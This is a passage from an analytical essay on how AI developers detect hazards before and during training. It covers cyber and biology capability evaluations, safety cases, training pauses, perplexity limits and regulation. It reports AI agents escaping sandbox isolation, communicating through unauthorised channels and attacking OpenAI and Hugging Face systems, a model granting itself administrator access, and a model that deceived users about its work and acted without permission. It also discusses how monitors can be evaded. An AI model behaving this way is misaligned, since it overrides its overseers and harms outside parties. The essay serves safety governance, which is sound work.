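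The result is weak evidence that the models made no difference. One more success in the group with models would have made the counts equal. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They therefore pooled all five tasks in the trial, which they had not planned to do, and estimated that models multiply success on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a modest hindrance to well over a doubling.

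Other measures suggested some benefit. The group with models had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and finished cell culture about six days sooner. Yet participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, probably because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching someone. Models also often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, which a beginner is unlikely to notice.

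Results were very different for tasks done at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The models alone often did better still, so the novices were not eliciting everything the models could do. A designer who relied on this study would expect a large hazard, but the laboratory trial is consistent with anything from no hazard to a substantial one.

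The participants' models included the Claude Opus 4 series, so this uncertainty concerns systems that companies had already finished, tested and released. The trial doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong to take precautions with Opus 4, since it did not exclude an effect of 2.6, which would matter a great deal. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. By the time they published it in February 2026, developers had newer models that nobody had put through such a trial.

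### Claude Mythos Preview and the jump in exploits

Cyber ability is quicker to measure, because a program can check whether an attack works. While training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw early signs of very strong general capabilities. It was worried enough that, for the first time, it spent 24 hours checking a model's behavior before allowing widespread internal use. Staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026. The company announced the model on 7 April and offered it only to selected partners, for defensive work, largely because of what testers had learned about its ability to attack software.

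*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes about a month of that testing. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times in a repeat of the experiment. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning.

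Carlini and colleagues write that they did not explicitly train the model for this ability. They attribute it to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at repairing software. If they are right, filtering documents about hacking out of the training data would not have removed the hazard. But this is the developers' explanation, not an experimental result. Programming exercises used in training may have unintentionally taught some of the component skills, and only a comparison with a differently trained model could establish how much they contributed.

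Anthropic had expected cyber capabilities to rise, but not by this much. In March it wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. That was true of Opus 4.6, but Anthropic's staff were already using its successor. An outsider who used the March statement to predict near-term capabilities would have been wrong within weeks.

Part of the surprise may have come from how small improvements at each step compound over a long task. Suppose each model made 300 attempts and an exploit needed 50 steps, all of which had to succeed. The success rate per step would then have to rise from about 0.905 to 0.990 for the number of successes to rise from 2 to 181. Scoring the steps separately might have given some warning.

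The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview independently and also found it ahead of its predecessors. AISI adds that cyber performance was already improving rapidly, from models that could barely complete beginners' tasks two years earlier. Public evidence therefore showed clearly that cyber capabilities were rising, but much less clearly how severe the danger had become. Existing tests were little help in measuring this. Mythos Preview solved most of Anthropic's older benchmarks, so testers had to look for unknown flaws in real software instead. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) identifies the model's ability to carry an attack all the way from a flaw to a complete sequence as the most concerning finding.

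### GPT-6 Astra from August to September

By August 2026 OpenAI knew from Anthropic's announcement that a frontier model could have such abilities. On 7 August it stated that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level in cybersecurity for Astra, a model it was still developing. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of evaluations and advice from experts. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on such targets given only a high-level goal.

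On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra met the threshold. Astra had scored 100 percent on a public test of exploit development, but OpenAI suspected that some of the material had been in Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in a browser component. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the evaluation it found and used two unreported flaws. Experts then directed it at a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it produced working attacks on both.

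The second statement, made 25 days after the first, probably reflects better evidence more than a more dangerous model, because OpenAI had put some of Astra's training on hold in that period, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes. 7 August is therefore the better date for the discovery, but it is the date of a test, and nobody knows when in training Astra gained these capabilities.

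OpenAI had anticipated the category in 2023 and had been preparing for High models since late 2025. But its definition of Critical doesn't specify a model size, amount of computation or date. The definition helps testers recognise the hazard when they meet it, but it doesn't give designers a limit on the scale of the next training run. OpenAI matched such abilities to a level of perplexity only after it had seen them.

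The finding came early enough to affect the release but too late to change the model's basic design. OpenAI had about four weeks to strengthen safeguards, and on 3 September it began to release Astra with its most advanced cyber abilities restricted.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI learned about a hazard from an actual attack. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that several OpenAI models were taking internal cybersecurity tests under reduced safeguards. They got around the controls meant to isolate them, communicated through unauthorised channels, and compromised OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face.

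OpenAI found out that its own models had carried out the attack only after it had investigated internally and asked for some credentials to be revoked. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs this sequence from a talk the company gave.

The main participant was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. A hazard assessment that starts just before release would have missed it. A model that can act on computer networks could harm outsiders from the first test that gives it tools, and perhaps during reinforcement learning, when it also uses tools.

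OpenAI had chosen some of the qualities that contributed. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI's report describes a model "trained to be highly persistent and diligent" and trained for collaboration among many agents. Neither quality looks dangerous alone, and a customer would want both. Their combination resembles that of the incompatible chemicals that the federal lists missed. Before training, a reviewer could have asked what a group of very persistent agents would do if they could not finish a task by permitted means.

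Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports more specific earlier signs, including evidence that training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behavior. In one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit parts of their environment. In a separate test, another internal model, from the same family as Astra, gave itself administrator access. Anthropic had reported in April that its own models on rare occasions took clearly disallowed actions.

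So OpenAI had reason to expect that agents would sometimes break rules, but a coordinated, multi-day attack on a company unconnected to the test went well beyond what it had prepared for. The attack also surprised at least one specialist, an outside investigator who calls it "an absolutely wild incident" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

The evidence is much stronger for the attack itself than for its origins. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the work of three people who spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. The account of the earlier warning signs therefore comes from OpenAI alone. In its technical report, OpenAI says it is still reviewing how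 it responds to alignment incidents that arise in training.

METR has since asked for investigations that go further back. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it wants investigators to establish whether particular reinforcement-learning runs produced the misbehavior, whether the misbehavior appeared suddenly, and whether the planned fixes address the cause. Without those answers, a developer planning its next model knows that the hazard exists but has only a suspicion about what to change.

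The incident improved the tests for later models. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation and added tempting targets in the surrounding systems, to see whether a model would attack those instead of doing its assigned work. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach the targets in 56 percent of simulated tests, while Astra never did. This result is encouraging, but it only covers a situation OpenAI already knew to check.

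### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. This result might have suggested that the problem was shrinking with each generation.

In late September, less than a month after Astra's release, OpenAI dropped its plan to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. In a *Wall Street Journal* interview quoted by Mowshowitz, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model was more deceptive than its predecessor and was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. Jain said it also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

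OpenAI had anticipated both problems, at least enough to test for them. It evidently had not predicted that more training would make them worse, or it would not have planned a release. A developer that had set its safeguards for 6.1 by extrapolating from the change between Sol and Astra would have made them too weak. Behavior may be harder to forecast than capability, since successive models usually become more capable but can become either more or less obedient.

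The case is also the least costly discovery in the table. OpenAI hopes to keep the same base model and train it further with reinforcement learning, which suggests it thinks the fault lies in post-training. Sam Altman, its chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business. If the diagnosis is right, a developer could find this hazard after training and still remove it by changing how it trained the model, without paying for another pretraining run. The diagnosis is probably wrong if the next version from that base has the same faults.

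### Hazards that leave no entry

These cases are public because two companies chose to describe them or because another company was the victim. The two companies also decide which tests to run and what counts as a finding. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic acknowledges that it discovered oversights late in its evaluations that could have led it to underestimate the model, and that its judgments rely more and more on subjective impressions. A developer with poorer tests, or less willingness to publish, would have fewer dangerous capabilities on record.

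Like the chemical accident databases, these records omit hazards that designers prevented. If developers had prevented a hazard by leaving something out of training, the tests would have found nothing, and readers of the system card would have no reason to credit the design. The records do describe add-on safeguards in detail. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two versions of one model, with Fable having extra safeguards against certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

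There are a few hints that earlier training choices affect how dangerous a model becomes. Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on that model's system card, that Opus 5 is weaker at cyberattacks and biological threats partly because Anthropic avoided relevant training. This seems to conflict with the explanation that Mythos Preview's cyber ability came from general improvement. Both could be true if the ability comes partly from general skill and partly from practice on related tasks. In that case, omitting some training could make a model less dangerous, but not harmless. OpenAI similarly credits Astra's better behavior partly to the composition of its pretraining data, but it also changed its reinforcement learning methods, so comparing Astra with Sol cannot separate the two effects.

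Anthropic also says that it filtered the training data for Mythos Preview, using methods that included deduplication and classification. It does not say which subjects, if any, the classifiers targeted. They may have made the model less useful to someone planning a biological attack, or they may have removed only spam. To measure the filtering's effect on the model, Anthropic would have to train a second model of the same size on the unfiltered data, which would cost about as much as training the first.

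## Company policies and laws: what is decided before training starts

System cards describe finished models, so they contain little about the decision to start training. OpenAI and Anthropic published much more about that decision in the months after the Hugging Face attack. A measure taken before training can change what the model will be able to do, add protection around the model, or postpone it. The advance knowledge each measure requires ranges from one simple calculation to a detailed account of the hazard.

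### Safety cases for reinforcement learning

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also applies the idea to development, including design and training. A developer who followed that approach would have to justify a training run before starting it, without a trained model to test.

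OpenAI's proposal of 29 September 2026 is narrower because it covers only reinforcement learning, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. By that stage the developer has a base model to test, so the proposal avoids the hardest form of the timing problem.

The proposal combines alignment training, containment and monitoring. Developers would use AI agents and human reviewers to check that the training tasks do not reward cheating. They would adjust the graders to penalise attempts to exploit the test environment, and track how often the model recognises that it is in a test. They would also use partly trained copies of the model to attack the sandbox, the closed environment it runs in, and then fix the gaps. A live monitor would alert someone on call and automatically pause the run. Nobody could edit the stored transcripts.

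Of these measures, only the changes to tasks and graders affect the model itself, while the sandbox and the monitor are add-on safeguards. A model that has never been rewarded for escaping a test may be less inclined to try, although it still has the skills it would need.

A safety case has to combine such measures into one argument. Suppose a run consists of 10 million attempts at tasks, and the model tries to escape in one of every 10,000. The sandbox fails against one escape attempt in 1,000, and the monitor misses one breach in 20. The developer should expect 1,000 escape attempts, one breach and 0.05 undetected breaches. But a model skilled enough to get through the sandbox may also be good at hiding from the monitor. If the monitor misses half of the real breaches, the expected number of undetected breaches is 0.5, ten times as high. A developer who had measured the monitor's miss rate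 only on clumsier misbehaviour would not know that the risk was higher.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". It concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each level of capability brings new complexity. In the example, a miss rate measured on the last model may be wrong for the next one. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubts that the proposal would be enough, but thinks carrying it out in full would be a huge improvement on current practice.

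### What OpenAI did during its pauses

OpenAI had already stopped some training twice by then. In August 2026 it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and used smaller runs to test the model's behavior and the safeguards, Help Net Security reported.

Most of the other work added protection. OpenAI isolated untrusted code more strongly, removed shared services that might be vulnerable, and extended its monitoring. Classifiers now inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company estimates that the monitoring adds 20 percent to the computation needed to run the monitored models.

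The second pause began after a model in training got onto the internet on 20 September through a configuration error. ITHome, a Chinese technology news site, reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The company has since built a control system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop instruction.

OpenAI based both pauses largely on hazards it had already seen. The pauses gave its engineers time to strengthen the systems around its models, and some of the August work on rewards may also have changed how later models behave. Neither pause was meant to make the next model less capable.

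OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Training belongs to the research stage, so by the time OpenAI reviews whether employees or customers may use a model, its data and architecture are fixed.

OpenAI relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training because it is less sure of the model's alignment at that stage. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the sandbox. Similarly, when process engineers cannot eliminate a hazardous material, they contain it and test the containment.

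### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Amodei had argued in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that companies should slow the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention could keep up. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January.

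A developer that delays pretraining can still change anything about the model. But Anthropic delayed its next model mainly to protect the weights from theft and to improve alignment, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. Better protection against theft is an important add-on safeguard, but it doesn't make the model any less capable.

Two of the measures described in Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* could affect the model itself. Anthropic is changing its pretraining data and reinforcement-learning tasks to improve alignment. It is also assessing whether major algorithmic advances are safe and easy to monitor before it uses them in training. That review happens early enough to reject an architecture that hides the model's reasoning. It is the closest thing in either company's announcements to the reviews that Kidam and colleagues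 wanted chemical companies to hold while still choosing a process. As Mathur describes them, neither measure targets a particular dangerous ability or limits the model's scale.

The newsletter Tech Trenches points out that outsiders can't check the delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts, and the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Tech Trenches still accepts that the company postponed something. Anthropic's stock-market prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk, had already disclosed a delay of more than a month.

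Independent evaluators inside the company could confirm the dates. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, but Mowshowitz says that AI companies have not given them the full employee-like access they promised. Even a confirmed date would reveal little about hazards, because Anthropic could start in January with the same design it would have used in November. A list of the data it had removed and the algorithmic advances it had rejected would be more informative.

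### Filters that companies report

OpenAI gave some information of this kind in the model card for gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models it released in August 2025. It reports that it filtered harmful content out of the pretraining data, especially hazardous knowledge about biosecurity. It reused filters it had built for GPT-4o to remove material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI intended the filtering to change what the models could do, and this required only a list of dangerous subjects and a classifier that recognised them.

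OpenAI then fine-tuned the larger model adversarially, as an attacker might, and concluded that even this version did not reach its High level in biology or cybersecurity. This is the right kind of test for weights that nobody can recall, but without an unfiltered model for comparison, it cannot show how much the filter contributed. The model might have stayed below High without the filter, so other developers cannot tell from gpt-oss whether the filter is worth copying.

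### A common limit on perplexity

In the post that gave OpenAI's perplexity figures, Pachocki proposes a policy for abilities that nobody has thought to filter out. He wants frontier developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and on a concrete achievement that would allow them to go beyond it, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. They would set further limits in the same way. They would also agree on how to evaluate models in the next range, and look for weaknesses in one another's safety cases by the time anyone first used those models.

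The best argument for the proposal is that a company can apply it before training without knowing which hazard to expect. A scaling law gives the expected loss of a planned run, and if that loss is below the limit, the company can choose a smaller run or wait. A perplexity limit also accounts for better training methods, which a computation limit does not. Suppose a new algorithm reaches the same loss with a tenth of the computation. A developer under a computation limit could still use all the computation allowed and train a much more capable model, while a developer under a perplexity limit would have to stop at the same loss as before.

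Pachocki expects this difference to matter soon. He thinks AI systems could produce a large number of advances in pretraining as early as 2027, much as they did in mathematics, and he doubts that research on alignment and monitoring would keep up. He also expects models in the next range of perplexity to be harder to audit and more aware of being tested. If he is right, tests for specific dangers will become less reliable during the period when developers most need them.

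A common limit would also ease the competitive pressure on a cautious company. According to the Greek technology site InfoCom, OpenAI cites its September pause as a costly decision made without knowing whether other companies applied similar standards. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. They favour basing these limits on perplexity combined with other evaluations.

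The most obvious difficulty is comparing companies. Their tokenizers and test data differ, and outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures because they come from its private code. Pachocki hopes greater openness will lead to measures that work across companies. An independent body could keep a secret set of text and report each model's loss on it in bits per byte, but companies might still disagree over which text to use.

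Gaming may be harder to prevent. With most benchmarks, companies want their models to look more capable than they are, but under a limit they would want them to look less capable. Suppose a model's average test loss may not fall below 0.70, and a fifth of the test text is code in a rare programming language. A model trained normally has a loss of 0.66 on the common languages and 0.70 on the rare one, for an average of 0.668, which is below the limit. If the developer leaves the rare language out of training, the loss on it might rise to 1.00. The average would then be 0.8 × 0.66 + 0.2 × 1.00, or 0.728, and the model would pass. It would be just as capable in the common languages, and the developer could teach it the rare one later through fine-tuning.

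Gains after pretraining are a more serious objection, because they don't require any dishonesty. A company that had reached the limit could put all its effort into reinforcement learning, scaffolds and longer reasoning, and produce new hazards without exceeding it. GPT-5.2 far outperformed GPT-4 even though their base perplexity was almost the same. This is presumably one reason Pachocki wants other measurements as well. If those measurements test particular abilities, though, someone has to name the abilities first, and the proposal loses much of its advantage.

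Monitorability is a partial exception, because a developer can measure how well a model's reasoning reveals its actions without listing every harmful thing it might do. InfoCom reports that OpenAI wants the conditions for passing the first limit to focus on monitorability. A model that is easy to monitor could still be very dangerous if someone stole it.

There is also no agreed numerical limit. Earlier results do not identify a safe value, so any limit would be a judgement about how fast to enter unfamiliar territory, which is still a defensible reason to set one.

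### If-then commitments

If-then commitments are a different approach. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, explains them in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. Under such a commitment, if an AI model has capability X, protective measures Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if necessary to ensure this. Companies and governments only have to agree on what to do if a danger arrives, not on whether it is close. Developers bear no extra cost for models without the capability.

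In Karnofsky's example, the tripwire, his term for the capability that triggers the commitment, is the ability to give a malicious person advice good enough for a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. A developer whose model had this ability could deploy it only where a determined person would reliably fail to get such advice, and would have to store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer who could not meet these conditions should not deploy the model or even keep it. Karnofsky says this probably means pausing development at the first warning signs, before a model reaches the tripwire.

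OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) similarly requires adequate safeguards before a model at the High level is deployed, and requires them during development too for a model at the Critical level. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes policies that include conditions for halting development if safeguards are inadequate. Under these policies, developers typically evaluate models during training, before deployment and afterwards. These commitments mostly add protection around a dangerous model, though halting development would postpone such a model.

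To use this approach, a developer must name the capability, have a test that detects it, and know which safeguards would be sufficient. OpenAI's 2025 framework shows how hard the test is to develop. OpenAI tracked a capability only if its risk was plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. It tracked biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It put long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards in a separate research category because it still needed to develop threat models and advanced tests for them. Fifteen months later, its agents got around their safeguards and attacked Hugging Face over several days. OpenAI had named the relevant abilities in advance but had not set thresholds for them.

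### Releasing safety policies early

In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), Karnofsky responds to the complaint that such policies are immature by arguing that companies should treat them like early versions of a product, which they publish, try out and revise. Regulators of nuclear power can quantify risk because they study a limited set of accidents that damage the reactor core, but the range of possible harms from AI is much broader and vaguer. To assess the danger from weapons advice alone, a developer would need to know which steps AI can help with, for which weapons and for which kinds of people.

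Karnofsky warns that good answers may not be available until models that clearly pose the danger exist. Mature risk management could take decades to develop, and he thinks it is unrealistic either to halt AI or to leave it unregulated for that long. He would rather critics ask how often a company revises its policy, and whether it lists and resolves the open questions, than fault each version for lack of rigour.

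This is a persuasive argument for starting early, but only some mistakes allow for revision. A developer can soon replace a test that proves too easy, but it cannot recall the weights of a dangerous model it released because its policy lacked the right tripwire. Collingridge's concept of control cost helps to separate these cases. A developer can experiment freely with how it writes reports and runs tests, but it needs a wider margin from the start for decisions it cannot undo. Revision can also loosen a policy. The 2025 update to OpenAI's framework removed persuasion, leaving the company to handle it through usage rules and other means.

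### An ability that arrives between tests

*OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a forum post from the time, describes the first version of OpenAI's framework. OpenAI planned to test for dangerous capabilities at least every time effective training computation, which includes an adjustment for better algorithms, doubled. Anthropic's early policy set the interval at a fourfold increase. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* objected that in-context learning had emerged fully over a fivefold increase, so another important ability might emerge over a threefold increase or less, between Anthropic's tests.

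Suppose a training run uses one unit of computation a week for 16 weeks, and a dangerous ability appears after week 5. A developer who tests each time total computation doubles, after weeks 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, finds the ability three weeks after it appears. A developer who tests at every fourfold increase, after weeks 1, 4 and 16, finds it only at the end of the run, eleven weeks after it appears. If the model has tools during that time, as it may in reinforcement learning, it could do damage before anyone applies the required safeguards.

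A developer can narrow the gap by testing more often and by acting at a lower score than the one that would indicate real danger. Neither step helps with an ability that has no test, and both are harder to plan when a model can improve without a major new training run.

A perplexity limit, by contrast, fails when a dangerous ability appears before the model reaches the limit, because the developer then has no reason to react. The developer should know almost immediately when the model does reach the limit, since it can calculate the loss as often as it likes during pretraining.

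| | Perplexity limit | If-then commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Needed in advance | A forecast of the loss and an agreed limit | A named ability, a test for it and adequate safeguards |
| Reason to act | The loss reaches the limit | A test finds the ability or a warning sign |
| Effect on the model | Holds back general capability | Leaves the ability in place, with protection around it |
| If an ability arrives early | No response while the loss is above the limit | No response until the next suitable test |
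| If it comes from post-training | Missed, unless another measurement detects it | Found, if the developer repeats the test |

A company could combine the two approaches by keeping each run's perplexity close to levels it has already studied and testing for named dangers along the way. The limit would reduce the number of unfamiliar abilities likely to appear at once, and the tests would check for the dangers experts had thought of. An unforeseen ability that emerged through post-training could still escape both.

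### The European computation threshold

The European Union's AI Act bases some duties on the amount of computation used to train a model, which a developer can calculate before training. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training uses more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets this condition or the developer learns that it will.

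At the usual six operations per parameter per token, training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. A company that has settled on this plan knows it will cross the threshold, so the two weeks can start, and even end, before training begins.

The duty to notify is easy to apply because it requires no knowledge of hazards, but for the same reason a notification contains little information about what the model will be able to do. According to the Indian newspaper Business Standard, once the law classifies a model as posing systemic risk, its developer must assess and mitigate that risk, test the model adversarially, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. None of these duties limits the model's scale.

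Article 52 allows a developer to argue, along with its notification, that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics, even though it exceeds the threshold. This gives design a possible role, since the developer could in principle base that argument on a narrow set of training data. It would need good evidence that the model would lack the dangerous abilities, and the filtering experiments suggest that this is much easier to show for a few precise subjects than for systemic risk as a whole.

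Companies may sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories write a safety framework that divides each systemic risk into tiers. They estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached, and justify the estimate. During development they run lighter evaluations at trigger points, which they can define by time, training computation or stage of development. The Code also gives filtering the training data as one example of a safety measure.

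The Code therefore calls for a forecast, but signatories can respond to a worrying one by preparing better safeguards instead of changing the data or the scale. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its obligations in California and the EU, shows how a company might use early evidence. Under the framework, OpenAI can assess risks throughout a model's life, based partly on outside research, expert advice and experience with other deployed models. All of this evidence is available before training, but OpenAI says only that the assessment "may" take place during development and does not promise one before each training run.

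### State laws and a proposed duty before training

California's SB 53 applies to developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. The largest must publish a safety framework, as well as a report on each new frontier model by the time they deploy it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Neither law requires a developer to assess a particular model's hazards before training it, and a developer that has published a framework can start its next training run without filing anything about that run.

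Amodei wants federal law to go further. Mathur reports that Amodei's proposal would require companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security risks before training a new frontier model, and would let regulators block the training if they judged the risk unacceptable. Anthropic's own delay was partly a demonstration of these principles.

Mowshowitz supports the requirement but doubts that anyone can write it in a way that rules out uninformative reports. He notes that Anthropic already maintains one framework to comply with SB 53 and another for its own decisions. Independent audits would help most with facts that exist before training. An auditor could check the planned computation, the forecast loss, the filters and what they remove, the results of small test runs, and whether the architecture lets the model reason at length outside readable text. The auditor would have almost no evidence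 to check if a company claimed that the finished model would be unable to plan a cyberattack.
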